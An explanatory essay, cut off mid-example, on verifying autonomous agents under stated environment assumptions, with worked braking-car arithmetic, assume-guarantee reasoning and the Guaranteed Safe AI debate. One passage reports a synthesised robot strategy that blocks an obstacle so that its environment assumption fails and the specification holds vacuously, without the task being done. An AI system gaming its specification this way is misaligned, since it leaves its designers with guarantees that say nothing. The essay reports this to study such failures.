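# Verifying an agent under assumptions about its environment, and checking those assumptions in simulation and the real world

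## The agent, its interface and the world outside it

Formal verification of autonomous systems is the attempt to prove, by logic or exhaustive computation, that a system that decides for itself what to do will behave as its designers require. Researchers have applied it to search-and-rescue robots, satellites, unmanned aircraft and cars. They can verify the program that makes the decisions because its designers can inspect every line of it. They cannot verify the world in which the program acts in the same way, because no list of what can happen there is ever complete. For example, lenses get dirty, motors wear out, and a driver may press the brake and the accelerator together.

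A proof about the behaviour of the whole system still needs a model of the world outside the agent. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) points out that any such model is an abstraction and therefore incomplete, so the proof is guaranteed to hold only if the actual environment matches the model. Smith (1985) made a similar argument in *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. He argued that people could not sleep more easily even if all new computer systems could be proven correct, because designers write programs in terms of their own model of the problem, and a mathematical proof does not cover the relation between that model and the world. Ladkin, in a commentary on the paper, calls this conclusion drastic. It is drastic as a case against proofs altogether,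 but it is hard to dispute as a warning that a proof needs other evidence beside it.

Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, surveyed 63 papers and concluded that modelling a robot within its physical environment had received little attention, probably because it is so complex. Sensors have blind spots and interfere with one another, parts degrade, and other objects move unpredictably. Some of the work they reviewed ignored the environment, and some assumed that it was static and known in advance. Probabilistic models handle uncertainty better, but the modeller must still specify each behaviour and its probability, so the models leave out unforeseen behaviours. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, still list unpredictable physical environments and black-box components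 among the field's main challenges.

One response is to avoid modelling the world in detail. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) argue in *Verifying autonomous systems* that nobody will ever have a precise model of the real world, and that it is sensible to verify the program that makes the choices instead. The rest of the system becomes a *black-box environment*, whose inner workings are not modelled, and the proof relies only on a few stated properties of its behaviour.

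### Agent, environment and interface

The *agent* is the decision-making program being verified. The *environment* is everything outside that program, including sensors, actuators, other software, people and the physical world. A car's brakes, its camera and the neural network that labels the camera's images are therefore part of the environment, even though they are in the same car as the agent.

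The boundary follows how engineers build many of these machines. Fisher and colleagues describe a layered design with the hardware at the bottom, continuous control systems above it, and a separate component for high-level choices on top. In an unmanned aircraft, the autopilot can fly to a destination on its own. The agent acts only to choose another destination or to handle a fault or an unexpected situation. It rarely works with exact sensor values. Other software usually sends it a yes-or-no signal that a value has crossed a threshold.

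A message of this kind is a *percept*, information that the agent receives from the environment. An *action* is a command that the agent sends to the environment. The fixed set of percepts and actions is the *interface*, and the sequence of percepts and actions in one run is a *trace*.

Ferrando and colleagues illustrate these ideas with an intelligent cruise control for a car on a motorway. The agent has four percepts:

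- `safe`: it is safe to accelerate;
- `at_speed_limit`: the car has reached its speed limit;
- `driver_brakes`: the human driver is braking;
- `driver_accelerates`: the human driver is accelerating.

Each of the four percepts is either present or absent when the agent polls the environment, so a poll can return any of 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The agent can accelerate, brake or maintain its speed. It starts with the goal of being at the speed limit and accelerates towards it if `safe` is present and the driver is touching neither pedal. When the driver presses the accelerator, the agent complies only if it is safe. One possible short trace is {`safe`}, accelerate, {`safe`, `at_speed_limit`}, maintain speed, {`at_speed_limit`}, brake. The agent brakes because `safe` is absent from the last poll.

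The cruise control is a *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agent, a program structured after the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of practical reasoning. Its beliefs are the information it holds about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The programmer supplies plans, each with a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs and a list of steps. For example, one plan is triggered by the goal of reaching the speed limit. It applies if the agent believes that it can accelerate and that it is not already accelerating or at the limit. The agent then records that it is accelerating, issues the command and waits. In each cycle, the program polls for percepts, turns them into beliefs, picks an intention, finds a plan that fits and carries out one step. Someone who wants to know why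 the agent braked can look up the beliefs and the plan that led to it. Farrell and colleagues describe choosing such symbolic programs as a compromise, since they are often easier to inspect and verify than machine-learned components but typically scale less well. In the cruise-control design, a learned component such as an image classifier can still provide input to the agent from the environment's side of the interface.

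### Safety and liveness

The requirements people want to prove fall into two classes. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. In temporal logic, □ means "at all future moments", ◇ means "at some future moment", and ¬ means "not". In their simplest forms, a safety property is written □¬bad and a liveness property is written ◇good.

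Fisher and colleagues give a safety property for an unmanned aircraft, taken from the British rules of the air. With **B** for "the agent believes", it reads

□(**B** taxiing → **B** taxi_clearance_given),

that is, whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it believes that it has clearance to taxi. A search-and-rescue robot in Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, has a requirement with a liveness part:

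**B** found_human → ◇(**B** is_free ∨ **I** make_free),

where ∨ is "or" and **I** means "the agent intends". If the robot believes it has found a trapped person, then at some later moment it either believes that the person is free or intends to free them.

Safety and liveness properties differ in what it takes to show a violation. Tripakis (2019) notes in *Formal Specification* that a safety violation has a finite error trace, while a liveness violation has an infinite one. A recording of an aircraft taxiing without clearance is enough to show a safety violation. But if a robot must eventually help someone, no finite recording can show that it has failed, because it might still help someone after the recording ends. This limits which violations can be detected by monitoring a running system, so engineers often add a deadline. "The car brakes within two seconds" is a safety property, because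 two seconds without braking are enough to refute it.

Both examples concern beliefs rather than facts, which is a deliberate choice by Dennis and colleagues. They replace □¬bad with □**B**¬bad, a condition on what the agent believes. (They gloss it as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", which is strictly weaker, because an agent with no belief either way would satisfy the gloss but not the formula.) The change makes the proof feasible, since the checker can read the agent's beliefs directly, but it limits the result to the agent's decisions. Fisher and colleagues openly accept this limit. Their rescue robot may leave an area only if it believes that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. If its sensors miss someone under the rubble, it will leave, and by their standard the agent has made no mistake. Since that person is still left behind, somebody has to examine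 the sensors as well.

### Model checking and over-approximation

*Model checking* means exploring every possible run of a model that has finitely many states. A program called a model checker takes the model and a property, and either confirms that the property holds in every run or returns a run that breaks it. Runs can go on for ever, but because there are finitely many states, every endless run must revisit one, so the exploration can stop. Testing and simulation cover only the runs that somebody chose to try.

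Dennis gives a very small example in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, a later paper with the same title as the 2013 article. An agent has two percepts, *obstacle* and *path*, and two plans, one to stop if there is an obstacle and one to follow the path if there is one. The required property is that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. This holds in three of the four possible cases. In the fourth, the agent perceives both an obstacle and a path, and the outcome depends on which plan has priority. If the programmer got the priorities wrong, the agent drives on. Dennis reports that errors like this, where several things happen at once, are typical of those the method finds.

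The cruise control has 16 cases per poll instead of four, so two polls in a row give 256 possible sequences and five give more than a million. The checker does not have to check every sequence separately, because many lead to the same state, but the number still grows fast enough to matter.

When nobody has modelled the motorway exactly, the cases to check usually come from an *over-approximation*, a model that permits everything the real environment can do and probably a good deal more. Let T(E) be the set of traces that can occur when the agent runs in a real environment E, and T(M) the set that can occur with the model M. If T(E) ⊆ T(M), and every trace in T(M) has the required property, then every trace in T(E) has it too. Nobody needs to know exactly what E does. However, the checker may raise false alarms by reporting failing runs that could never occur on a road.

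The extreme case is the *unrestricted environment*, which allows every combination of percepts at every step. After the agent issues the command to brake, the next poll may return anything. A safety property proved in this environment holds whatever percepts the agent receives, but many liveness properties cannot be proved. For example, however good the program is, we cannot prove that the car eventually reaches its speed limit, because the model contains runs in which the percept `at_speed_limit` never arrives. Proving more requires assumptions about the environment.

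*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) similarly proposes AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees that hold relative to a model of the world. The model should cover all future effects relevant to the safety requirement, using conservative over-approximation where feasible, but it need not be complete.

### Assume, prove, discharge

*Verification* checks whether the program is correct under the model, while *validation* checks whether the model fits the world. Fisher and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they separate the correctness of an agent's choices, given its beliefs, from the accuracy of those beliefs. Their article deals only with the correctness of the choices.

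The work as a whole has three steps:

1. State the *environment assumptions*, the properties of the environment's behaviour on which the proof will rely.
2. Prove that the agent meets its requirement in every environment that satisfies them. The result is a *guarantee*, and it is conditional on the assumptions.
3. *Discharge* the assumptions: for each environment to which someone connects the agent, supply evidence by proof, test or observation that the environment satisfies them.

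Fisher and colleagues studied a satellite controlled by an agent. They could not prove that the agent always believes the satellite is on its planned path, since venting from a broken fuel line can push it off. So they assumed that whenever the agent calls on the path-planning software, it eventually believes the satellite has reached the path, and that whenever it switches on path maintenance, it continues to believe the satellite is there. From these assumptions they proved that, from some point on, the agent always believes the satellite is on the path. Evidence for the assumptions has to come from outside this proof, for example from control engineers who analyse the planning algorithm with their own mathematics. Fisher and colleagues also tried weaker assumptions that allow for thruster faults beyond repair. They could then prove only that eventually the agent either always believes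 the satellite is on the path or has informed ground control of a problem.

The proof can be reused for every satellite that runs the same agent. The evidence about thrusters and planning software is harder to reuse, and some of it may have to be gathered again for a new craft or orbit. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats this as a statistical problem, recording the system's trajectories in the new environment and then computing how confident one can be that the old abstract model still describes them.

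None of this is possible unless designers state their assumptions. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, meaning physical machinery under computer control. They conclude that researchers rarely state their assumptions in a precise and testable form, and often underspecify those about sensing and perception. Vagueness there is a problem because an agent gets almost all its information about the world through sensors.

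### One agent, several environments

The three steps fit together only if the agent in the proof is the agent on the road. The interface makes this possible. The agent's code polls for percepts and issues actions, and no line of it depends on where the percepts come from. Engineers can therefore exchange whatever lies behind the interface and leave the agent alone. For the cruise control of Ferrando and colleagues the options look like this:

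| Behind the interface | Source of the percepts | Destination of the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Model checker | A Java class that generates every permitted combination | The same class, which then generates the next combinations |
| Motorway simulator | Simulated vehicle speeds, which software converts into percepts | The simulator, as acceleration values |
| Physical vehicle | Sensor readings, which software converts into percepts | The vehicle's control system |

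Ferrando and colleagues worked with the model checker and the simulator, and report that similar agents have run on physical vehicles. Their model checker can execute only Java programs, so the proof cannot include the simulator or the car, and a Java class stands in for both. The checker runs the agent's own program, whereas many model checkers work on a simplified description of a program, and simplifying can introduce errors. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends BDI agents partly because the checker examines the code that the agent will run in operation, and does so beforehand, without slowing the agent.

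The table also shows that the proof does not cover the software that converts speeds and sensor readings into percepts, because that software is on the environment's side of the interface. Ferrando and colleagues call it an abstraction engine. Someone has to decide how close the car ahead may come before the engine withdraws `safe`, and that decision is part of the engine. If the engine works correctly with the simulator's clean data but misjudges distances from a real radar, the car can run into the one in front even though the agent's code is unchanged and its proof is still valid.

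## What a proof under environment assumptions establishes

A car can hit the one in front while the proof about its agent stays valid, because what the proof establishes is a conditional statement. Let M be the agent, A the environment assumptions and P the property that the designers want. The statement reads:

> For every environment E, if E satisfies A, then M running with E satisfies P.

Computer scientists write this as ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩. The statement doesn't mention any particular motorway, radar or simulator, and whoever proves it doesn't need to know which environments exist. It covers every environment that satisfies A, including those nobody has built yet. If an environment breaks A, the agent may do well or badly there, and the proof doesn't show which.

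To draw a conclusion about one particular car, someone also has to discharge A for that car. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write this step as a rule of inference. If M ∥ E stands for the agent and the environment running together, and "true" for the absence of any assumption, the rule is

⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ E ⟨A⟩, therefore ⟨true⟩ M ∥ E ⟨P⟩.

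In their example, an aircraft steers itself along a taxiway using a camera and a neural network that estimates its position. They took the controller and the motion of the aircraft as M, and the camera and the network as E. (A BDI agent's designers would put the motion of the aircraft in E, but the logic is the same.) An algorithm computed which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft on the taxiway. They used these sequences as A, so ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ held by construction. But they judged it infeasible to prove ⟨true⟩ E ⟨A⟩, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and the changing light precisely.

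### Substituting a simulator or the real world

E stands for any environment, so the proof applies to both a simulator and the real world. The agent has property P in either one if that one satisfies A, regardless of how closely the simulator resembles the world. A crude simulator in which cars are rectangles on a straight line may satisfy A, so a proof that the simulator satisfies A is no evidence that the world does.

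Another environment can be substituted for the one in the proof only if it has the same interface. The cruise control has four percepts, so its proof covers 16 combinations per poll. If the road version of the car also delivers a percept `driver_asleep`, there are 32 combinations, and the proof does not cover the other 16.

Each percept and action must also keep its meaning, which is harder to check because the program may keep running when a meaning changes. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes a small program that computes distance travelled from satellite positioning data. Each data point has a timestamp, a latitude and a longitude. If a better sensor is fitted that also sends the altitude, a version of the program that reads one number at a time will read the altitude as the next timestamp and the real timestamp as a latitude.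 A second version reads a line at a time and ignores the altitude. But if the sensor stops sending line breaks, this version reads only the first point and computes a wrong distance, even though every number it has read is within its permitted range.

The percept `safe` can also mean different things in the two environments. If the simulator measures the gap between the centres of two cars and the road version measures it between their bumpers, the two measurements differ by a car's length.

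The proof also requires that the agent and environment affect each other only through the interface, because it is about traces, which contain only percepts and actions. Suppose the agent in the physical car shares a processor with the software that labels camera images. When the agent takes a long time to decide, the labels arrive late, even though the agent has issued no action. This hidden channel disappears when engineers run the simulator on a separate machine.

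Finally, the agent's reaction time has to stay within the limit assumed in the proof. Many simulators pause simulated time while the agent decides, so any such limit holds automatically. A real car keeps moving while the agent decides, so engineers have to measure the delay in the vehicle itself.

### A braking car

A small calculation shows how the parts fit together. A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The agent commands the car to brake as soon as the sensor reports the obstacle within T metres. The required property P is that the car does not reach the obstacle while still moving. The environment assumptions are:

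- the reported distance is wrong by at most 2 m;
- at most 0.5 s passes between the moment the reported distance falls to T and the moment the brakes take full effect, including the wait for the next poll;
- from then on, the car decelerates by at least 5 m/s² until it stops.

During the delay the car covers up to 20 × 0.5 = 10 m. Braking from speed v at deceleration a takes v²/2a, here 400/10 = 40 m. The car therefore needs 50 m of road, and since a report of 52 m may mean a true distance of 50 m, the designers have to add the 2 m of sensor error:

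T = 10 + 40 + 2 = 52 m.

Suppose it rains and the brakes achieve only 3 m/s². Braking takes 400/6 ≈ 67 m, and with the delay the car needs about 77 m. The agent still brakes at a reported 52 m, as its designers proved it would. If the true distance is 50 m, the car hits the obstacle at about 45 km/h. The proof contains no mistake, but it does not apply here because the wet road does not satisfy A.

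The designers could assume 3 m/s² instead of 5. T then rises to about 79 m, and the new proof covers both dry and wet roads. On ice, with 1 m/s², the same formula gives 212 m. A weaker assumption covers more environments, but in this case the car must brake earlier for everything and the sensor needs a longer range.

The calculation also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that the obstacle first appears in the sensor's reports at 52 m or more. Suppose the car comes round a bend on a dry road and the sensor first reports a stopped lorry at 35 m, which is the correct distance. The agent brakes at once, but 25 m remain after the delay, and the car hits the lorry at about 44 km/h even though all three listed assumptions hold.

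Rain makes a listed assumption false but leaves the theorem true, whereas the lorry round the bend is a counterexample to the theorem as the list states it. A sound checker could not have proved that theorem. In practice, a checker may still report success because somebody wrote the missing assumption into the model without noticing. For example, if every run of the model starts with the obstacle 200 m away, the model leaves out the bend, and the assumption appears only in the line of code that sets the starting distance.

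Dennis and colleagues warn that assumptions can be buried so deep in an executable model that neither its users nor its modellers are aware of them. To keep the assumptions visible, they first model-check the agent in an unrestricted environment. Engineers then add hypotheses about the environment as separate logical statements and derive further properties from them. For the braking car, the model checker would establish that the agent issues the braking command whenever it believes that the obstacle is within 52 m. Engineers would then use written statements about sensors, brakes and roads to derive that the car stops. If they learn more about the roads, they can revise those statements without changing the checked agent.

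*Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (Zave and Jackson, 1997) expresses this division of labour as S, K ⊢ R, which means that R must follow logically from S and K together. R is the requirement, a condition on the world, such as that the car does not hit the obstacle. S is the specification of the machine's behaviour at the interface, such as braking when the reported distance falls to 52 m. K is domain knowledge, the facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does, such as the friction of the road. A programmer can make S true by writing the right program, but no program can make K true, so the gap between model and world that Smith described lies in K.

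### When two components assume each other

The notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ grew out of work on programs that run at the same time, where each program is part of the others' environment. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, studied programs that exchange messages, and Jones (1983), in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, studied programs that change the same variables. Jones gave each program a rely condition, which limits the changes other programs may make, and a guarantee condition, which limits its own. With either method, a designer can verify one program without seeing the code of the others.

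Proving that each of two programs behaves well provided that the other does is circular. Such reasoning can be sound, although it seems to prove nothing about either program. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses a small example to show when it is sound. One program repeatedly copies the value of d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d. Both variables start at 0.

Suppose the safety property is that c and d are always 0. The program that writes c keeps it at 0 as long as d has been 0, and the other program keeps d at 0 as long as c has been 0. If either variable ever changed, there would be a first step at which this happened. Both variables would have been 0 until then, so both programs' assumptions would have held, and each program would have had to write another 0. This contradicts the change, so both variables stay at 0 forever. The argument depends on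 each guarantee lasting one step longer than the assumption behind it. Misra and Chandy had built this into their definition, under which a process keeps its commitment up to and including the next message if its assumption has held so far.

The earlier argument does not extend to the liveness property that each variable is eventually 1, because a liveness property has no first moment at which it fails. Here, c will eventually be 1 if d eventually is, and vice versa, yet both variables stay at 0 forever.

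Suppose two delivery robots meet at a narrow doorway, and each guarantees that it will go through if the other eventually does. If each waits for the other to go first, both guarantees hold but neither robot moves. One robot has to make progress without relying on the other, for example by being programmed to go after ten seconds regardless. The other robot's progress then follows. Abadi and Lamport's general theorem therefore lets proofs about components rely in a circle on the safety part of each other's guarantees, but not on the liveness part.

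Agents and their physical surroundings can depend on each other in a similar way. Brakes may deliver 5 m/s² only if the agent has not been braking continuously for several minutes, and the agent may be able to avoid braking for that long only if the brakes deliver 5 m/s². Both guarantees are safety properties, so the circular argument is sound, provided that each side keeps its guarantee for one step longer than the other has kept its own. Dennis and colleagues use assume-guarantee methods of this kind for systems of several agents. They check each agent alone and combine the results by deduction, which keeps the number of cases manageable.

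### Guarantees that are true but empty

A statement of the form "if A, then P" is true whenever A is false, so a proof of it may establish nothing about the agent.

This can happen when assumptions contradict each other. Suppose one engineer assumes that the brakes always deliver a deceleration of at least 5 m/s². Another adds that the road is wet and that no car decelerates by more than 3 m/s² on a wet road. No environment satisfies both engineers' assumptions, so ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ holds for any P. The checker will confirm that the car stops in time, that it stops within one metre, and that it never stops. It will confirm the same properties for an agent that ignores obstacles.

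A contradiction among forty assumptions from several teams is easy to miss. One test is to ask the checker to prove something absurd. If it succeeds, the assumptions may contradict each other. Another test is to produce a run, for example in a simulator, in which every assumption holds. One run is little evidence about the agent, but it shows that the assumptions are compatible for as long as the run lasts.

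The contradiction may also affect only some situations. If the designers of the cruise control assume that drivers never press both pedals at once, they can prove anything about what the car does when a driver presses both. The proof is still informative about other situations, so the test with an absurd property finds the problem only if the property is about a driver pressing both pedals.

The agent can also make an assumption false. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show this in a maze of three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the only way between the rows is through the middle column. A robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners forever. A second robot, treated as an obstacle, moves through the same maze. If the obstacle stayed in the middle forever,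 the first robot's task would be impossible. The designers therefore assume that the obstacle keeps visiting its own two corners, the lower left and the upper right.

They gave this specification to *slugs*, a tool for *synthesis*, which means generating an agent's strategy automatically from assumptions and required guarantees. The sensible strategy is to wait until the obstacle has passed and then cross. Instead, *slugs* produced a strategy in which the robot waits until the obstacle has moved to the upper row, then goes to the lower left cell and stays there forever. This prevents the obstacle from ever returning to its corner, so the assumption is false. The implication from assumption to guarantee is therefore true, and the robot meets its specification without doing its task. According to Majumdar and colleagues, synthesis tools regularly produce strategies of this kind.

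A hand-written agent could also accidentally cause an assumption about its environment to fail. Suppose a car's agent brakes so often that the brakes overheat and can no longer slow the car at 5 m/s². If the car then hits something, the conditional guarantee still holds, because the assumption about the brakes failed first.

A stricter reading of "E satisfies A" does not solve this problem. When Păsăreanu and colleagues define ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, they require A to hold only of the agent and the environment together. Their rule of inference is stricter, because its second premise requires E to satisfy A by itself, with no assumption about the agent connected to it. But no obstacle in the maze can be guaranteed to visit its corner whatever the robot does, and no real brakes can be guaranteed to deliver 5 m/s² however they are treated. On the stricter reading, no environment satisfies A, so the guarantee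 is empty for the same reason as when the assumptions contradict each other.

As a remedy, Majumdar and colleagues propose an additional requirement on the agent, which they call *non-conflictingness*. After every finite sequence of moves, there must still be some continuation in which the environment meets its liveness assumptions. A robot that stays in the lower left cell forever violates this requirement because it leaves the obstacle no such continuation. Rewriting the assumptions or the guarantee cannot achieve the same effect, because non-conflictingness depends on the alternatives open at each point and so is not a property of single traces. Their algorithm finds the sensible strategy for the maze, and its running time grows with the square of the number of states, as it does for the usual method.

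*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) starts from specifications that no agent could meet in an unrestricted environment and computes an assumption that makes them achievable. The assumption should constrain only the environment and be as weak as possible, since otherwise a designer could always "solve" the problem by assuming the very thing to be proved. Even when an assumption meets both conditions, the agent may be able to prevent the environment from satisfying it, so the agent's strategy must still be checked.

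### The dispute over advanced AI

Some researchers want to use the same conditional form for AI systems far more capable than a cruise control. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al.) replaces A with a model of the world, and sorts such models into levels by the safety they would provide. At level 0 there is no model, and the assumptions are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Level 2 is a machine-learned family of causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature. At level 3 human experts audit the causal models in full, and at level 4 there is a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law. Level 5 also has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. This is equivalent to leaving the environment unrestricted and has the same drawback.

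Critics object that the hard part, showing that the world model matches the world, still has to be done. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He does not oppose formal verification as one method among several, but he would rather spend the effort on asking directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson, quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the position paper's authors, makes a similar case with the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. He says the guarantee covered only the internal design of the onboard software, not the landing or even a short circuit in the computer.

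The critics are right that any proof of ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ still depends on A. The proof shifts the problem to checking A, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what A contains. For the braking car, A concerns a handful of quantities that engineers can measure, which is a real gain. If P is that no human comes to harm, it is much less clear what assumptions A would contain or when the list would be complete.

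*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that every strategy for safe AI, including testing, rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. For example, a million miles without an accident is good evidence that a self-driving car is safe only if other drivers keep behaving as they did during the test, and they may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. This is a good reply to people who prefer testing because it seems to need no assumptions, but it does not show that an adequate world model can be built.

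The paper offers another argument for that. The scenarios that cause most concern involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and if such an AI is possible, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible too. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI carrying out a plan only has to predict the results of one course of action well enough, and can correct itself on the way, while a guarantee has to cover every course of action the AI might take. The argument also doesn't show that people could read and audit the model inside such an AI.

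The paper also proposes to include the model's unreliability in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the AI satisfies its specification for n steps in the model, then the AI should satisfy it in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ten steps a second, an hour has 36,000 steps, so a 99% guarantee for one hour requires an ε below about 3 in 10 million. The formula is sound, but it is hard to see what evidence could establish so small an ε for an open environment. Dickson had accused the programme of promising failure rates of 0%, and Martinez Suñe replies that the approach relies only on a bound that can be quantified.

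Much of the disagreement is about whether useful over-approximations of the real world exist. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model need not be exact to be sound. For example, a model can be right that the temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. Likewise, one could show that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a human body, by checking each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that none of them lets the virus in. This test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, since over-approximations usually rule out some safe cases, and the reply concedes that the test is beyond present capabilities.

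The reply's table-tennis example is less convincing. Google DeepMind trained a robot entirely in simulation, using three additional springs to model the soft rubber of the bat, and it played well enough to beat most humans. But the simplification has no proven error bound, as the reply notes. A robot can win at table tennis even if it mispredicts some shots, but a safety proof needs a model that covers the worst case.

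A critic commenting on the reply calls the claim that informative over-approximations are feasible "risible", and adds that the run-time monitoring the reply recommends would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The second remark is mistaken, because a conditional guarantee doesn't establish that its condition holds, and monitoring is one way to find out. Another commenter asks how anyone would over-approximate human psychology. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests modelling people as free to do anything within some set of behaviours. But the larger the set, the closer the model comes to an unrestricted environment and the less one can prove. The reply accepts much of this, describing the approach as best suited to well-understood domains without chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and as unpromising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual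 people do.

Safeguarded AI, the largest programme built on these ideas, is funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and has since changed course. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple said the programme had cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because general-purpose AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the needed skills anyway. He thought the money would achieve more if spent on tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and his leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

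In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, Ammann reported in May 2026 that £18 million had moved from machine learning to these tools. The original plan also sought international agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers", but Ammann now considers timely agreement less likely. The applications work now starts with cybersecurity, which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes as a shift away from the physical systems first targeted. ARIA cites urgency and the pace of AI as its reasons, but the change also favours problems in which more of the environment is software and therefore easier to describe exactly. Ammann comes close to agreeing with the critics' central point, writing that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which people have to audit carefully.

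Other researchers hope to learn the world model from data and still analyse it formally. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents refine a predictive model as they act and build a symbolic abstraction of it for verification. It cites earlier work in which the error of such an abstraction can be measured. Measuring it helps, but the error must still be small in the situations that matter for safety. For the braking car, a model could predict stopping distances almost perfectly over a year of mostly dry days and still be wrong by 27 m in the rain. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or planning can also lead to unsafe decisions.

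## Checking an agent program against every possible input

Engineers can check an agent's decisions without a predictive model of the world. Dennis and colleagues run the agent's own program in a model checker that supplies every combination of percepts, which establishes how the agent responds to any of them. Xu's *Verifying Autonomous Agents in Dynamic Environment* contrasts simulation, which shows one run in one environment, with verification, which aims to cover all possible behaviours in all possible environments.

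### Branching and backtracking

The agents are BDI programs written in Gwendolen, a language whose interpreter is a Java program. Java PathFinder is a Java virtual machine that, unlike an ordinary one, can save a program's complete state, return to it later and continue along a different path. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) adds access to the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions during the run.

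The Java class that stands in for the world decides at random whether to send the agent each percept. An ordinary run follows only one result of each choice, but AJPF explores both. It saves the state, follows one result as far as it can, then goes back and follows the other. A branch ends when it reaches a state that AJPF has already explored. AJPF also turns the property to be proved into a small automaton that checks each run in step with the program. The state counts it reports are for the program and automaton combined.

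Whoever verifies the agent has to list the percepts it could receive, but doesn't have to say how likely each one is, what caused it or whether it fits the previous one. Dennis and colleagues read the code of the abstraction engine, which turns sensor data into percepts, and listed every percept it could send. For messages between agents, they read the code of the senders, so their results do not cover unknown agents or corrupted messages. They did this by hand and would like to automate it to avoid missing inputs.

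The Java class also fixes when percepts can change, so the environment is unrestricted only in what it can send. In the satellite study described below, percepts change only when the agent acts, because Dennis and colleagues treated reasoning as instantaneous to keep the search small. If a real thruster breaks while the agent is choosing a plan, the resulting percept may arrive at a moment that AJPF never explored.

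### Properties about beliefs

AJPF checks formulas built from temporal operators and five kinds of statement about an agent:

- **B** f: the agent's program can derive f from its beliefs;
- **G** f: the agent has the goal f;
- **I** f: the agent has the goal f and has selected a plan to achieve it;
- **A** f: the last action that changed the environment was f, and this agent performed it;
- **P** f: f is a percept that currently holds in the environment.

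Here f has to be a single fact, such as `safe`. The general pattern □**B**¬bad therefore does not fit the language as it stands, and designers need a positive belief that represents the absence of danger. For the cruise control, the property is

□(**A** accelerate → **B** safe).

With this choice, if the sensor stops reporting, `safe` disappears and the agent may not accelerate. If the designers had instead used a percept `danger` and required only that the agent never accelerate while it believes `danger`, an agent with a failed sensor could accelerate and the program would still pass the check.

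Dennis and colleagues replace facts with beliefs, so the formula above no longer depends on whether the agent's beliefs are true. A program that starts out believing `safe` and never revises the belief satisfies it while ignoring its sensors. Engineers can catch this fault inside the software by using **P** to compare the agent's beliefs with the available percepts. AJPF cannot check whether those percepts match the actual gap between two cars.

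### The search-and-rescue robot

The robot searches a grid of squares for a trapped person. It can detect the person only when both are in the same square. It picks an unchecked square and moves there. If it sees nobody, it records the square as empty and picks another. It continues until it sees a person or believes that the whole area is empty.

The only percept is whether the robot sees a human, so AJPF explores two possibilities at each poll. On a grid of three by three squares, it established that

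□¬**B** human → (◇**B** at(0,0) ∧ ◇**B** at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ◇**B** at(2,2)).

In words, the property is that either the robot at some point believes it sees a human, or for each of the nine squares there is a time when it believes it is there. The check took 14 seconds and involved 13 states. The result holds only for this grid, because the language can express "for every square" only by listing the squares.

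The formula is about where the robot believes it is. In this program, the robot records that it is in the new square and then issues the command to move, without perceiving its position, so the formula would hold even if the robot failed to move. Dennis and colleagues kept the program this way for simplicity, and warn that it would be dangerous in practice.

To show that the robot finds the person, they added three assumptions about the world:

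- *Correct sensors*: the robot believes that it sees a human whenever the two share a square, and never otherwise.
- *Correct movement*: at all times, the robot believes that it is in a square if and only if it is there.
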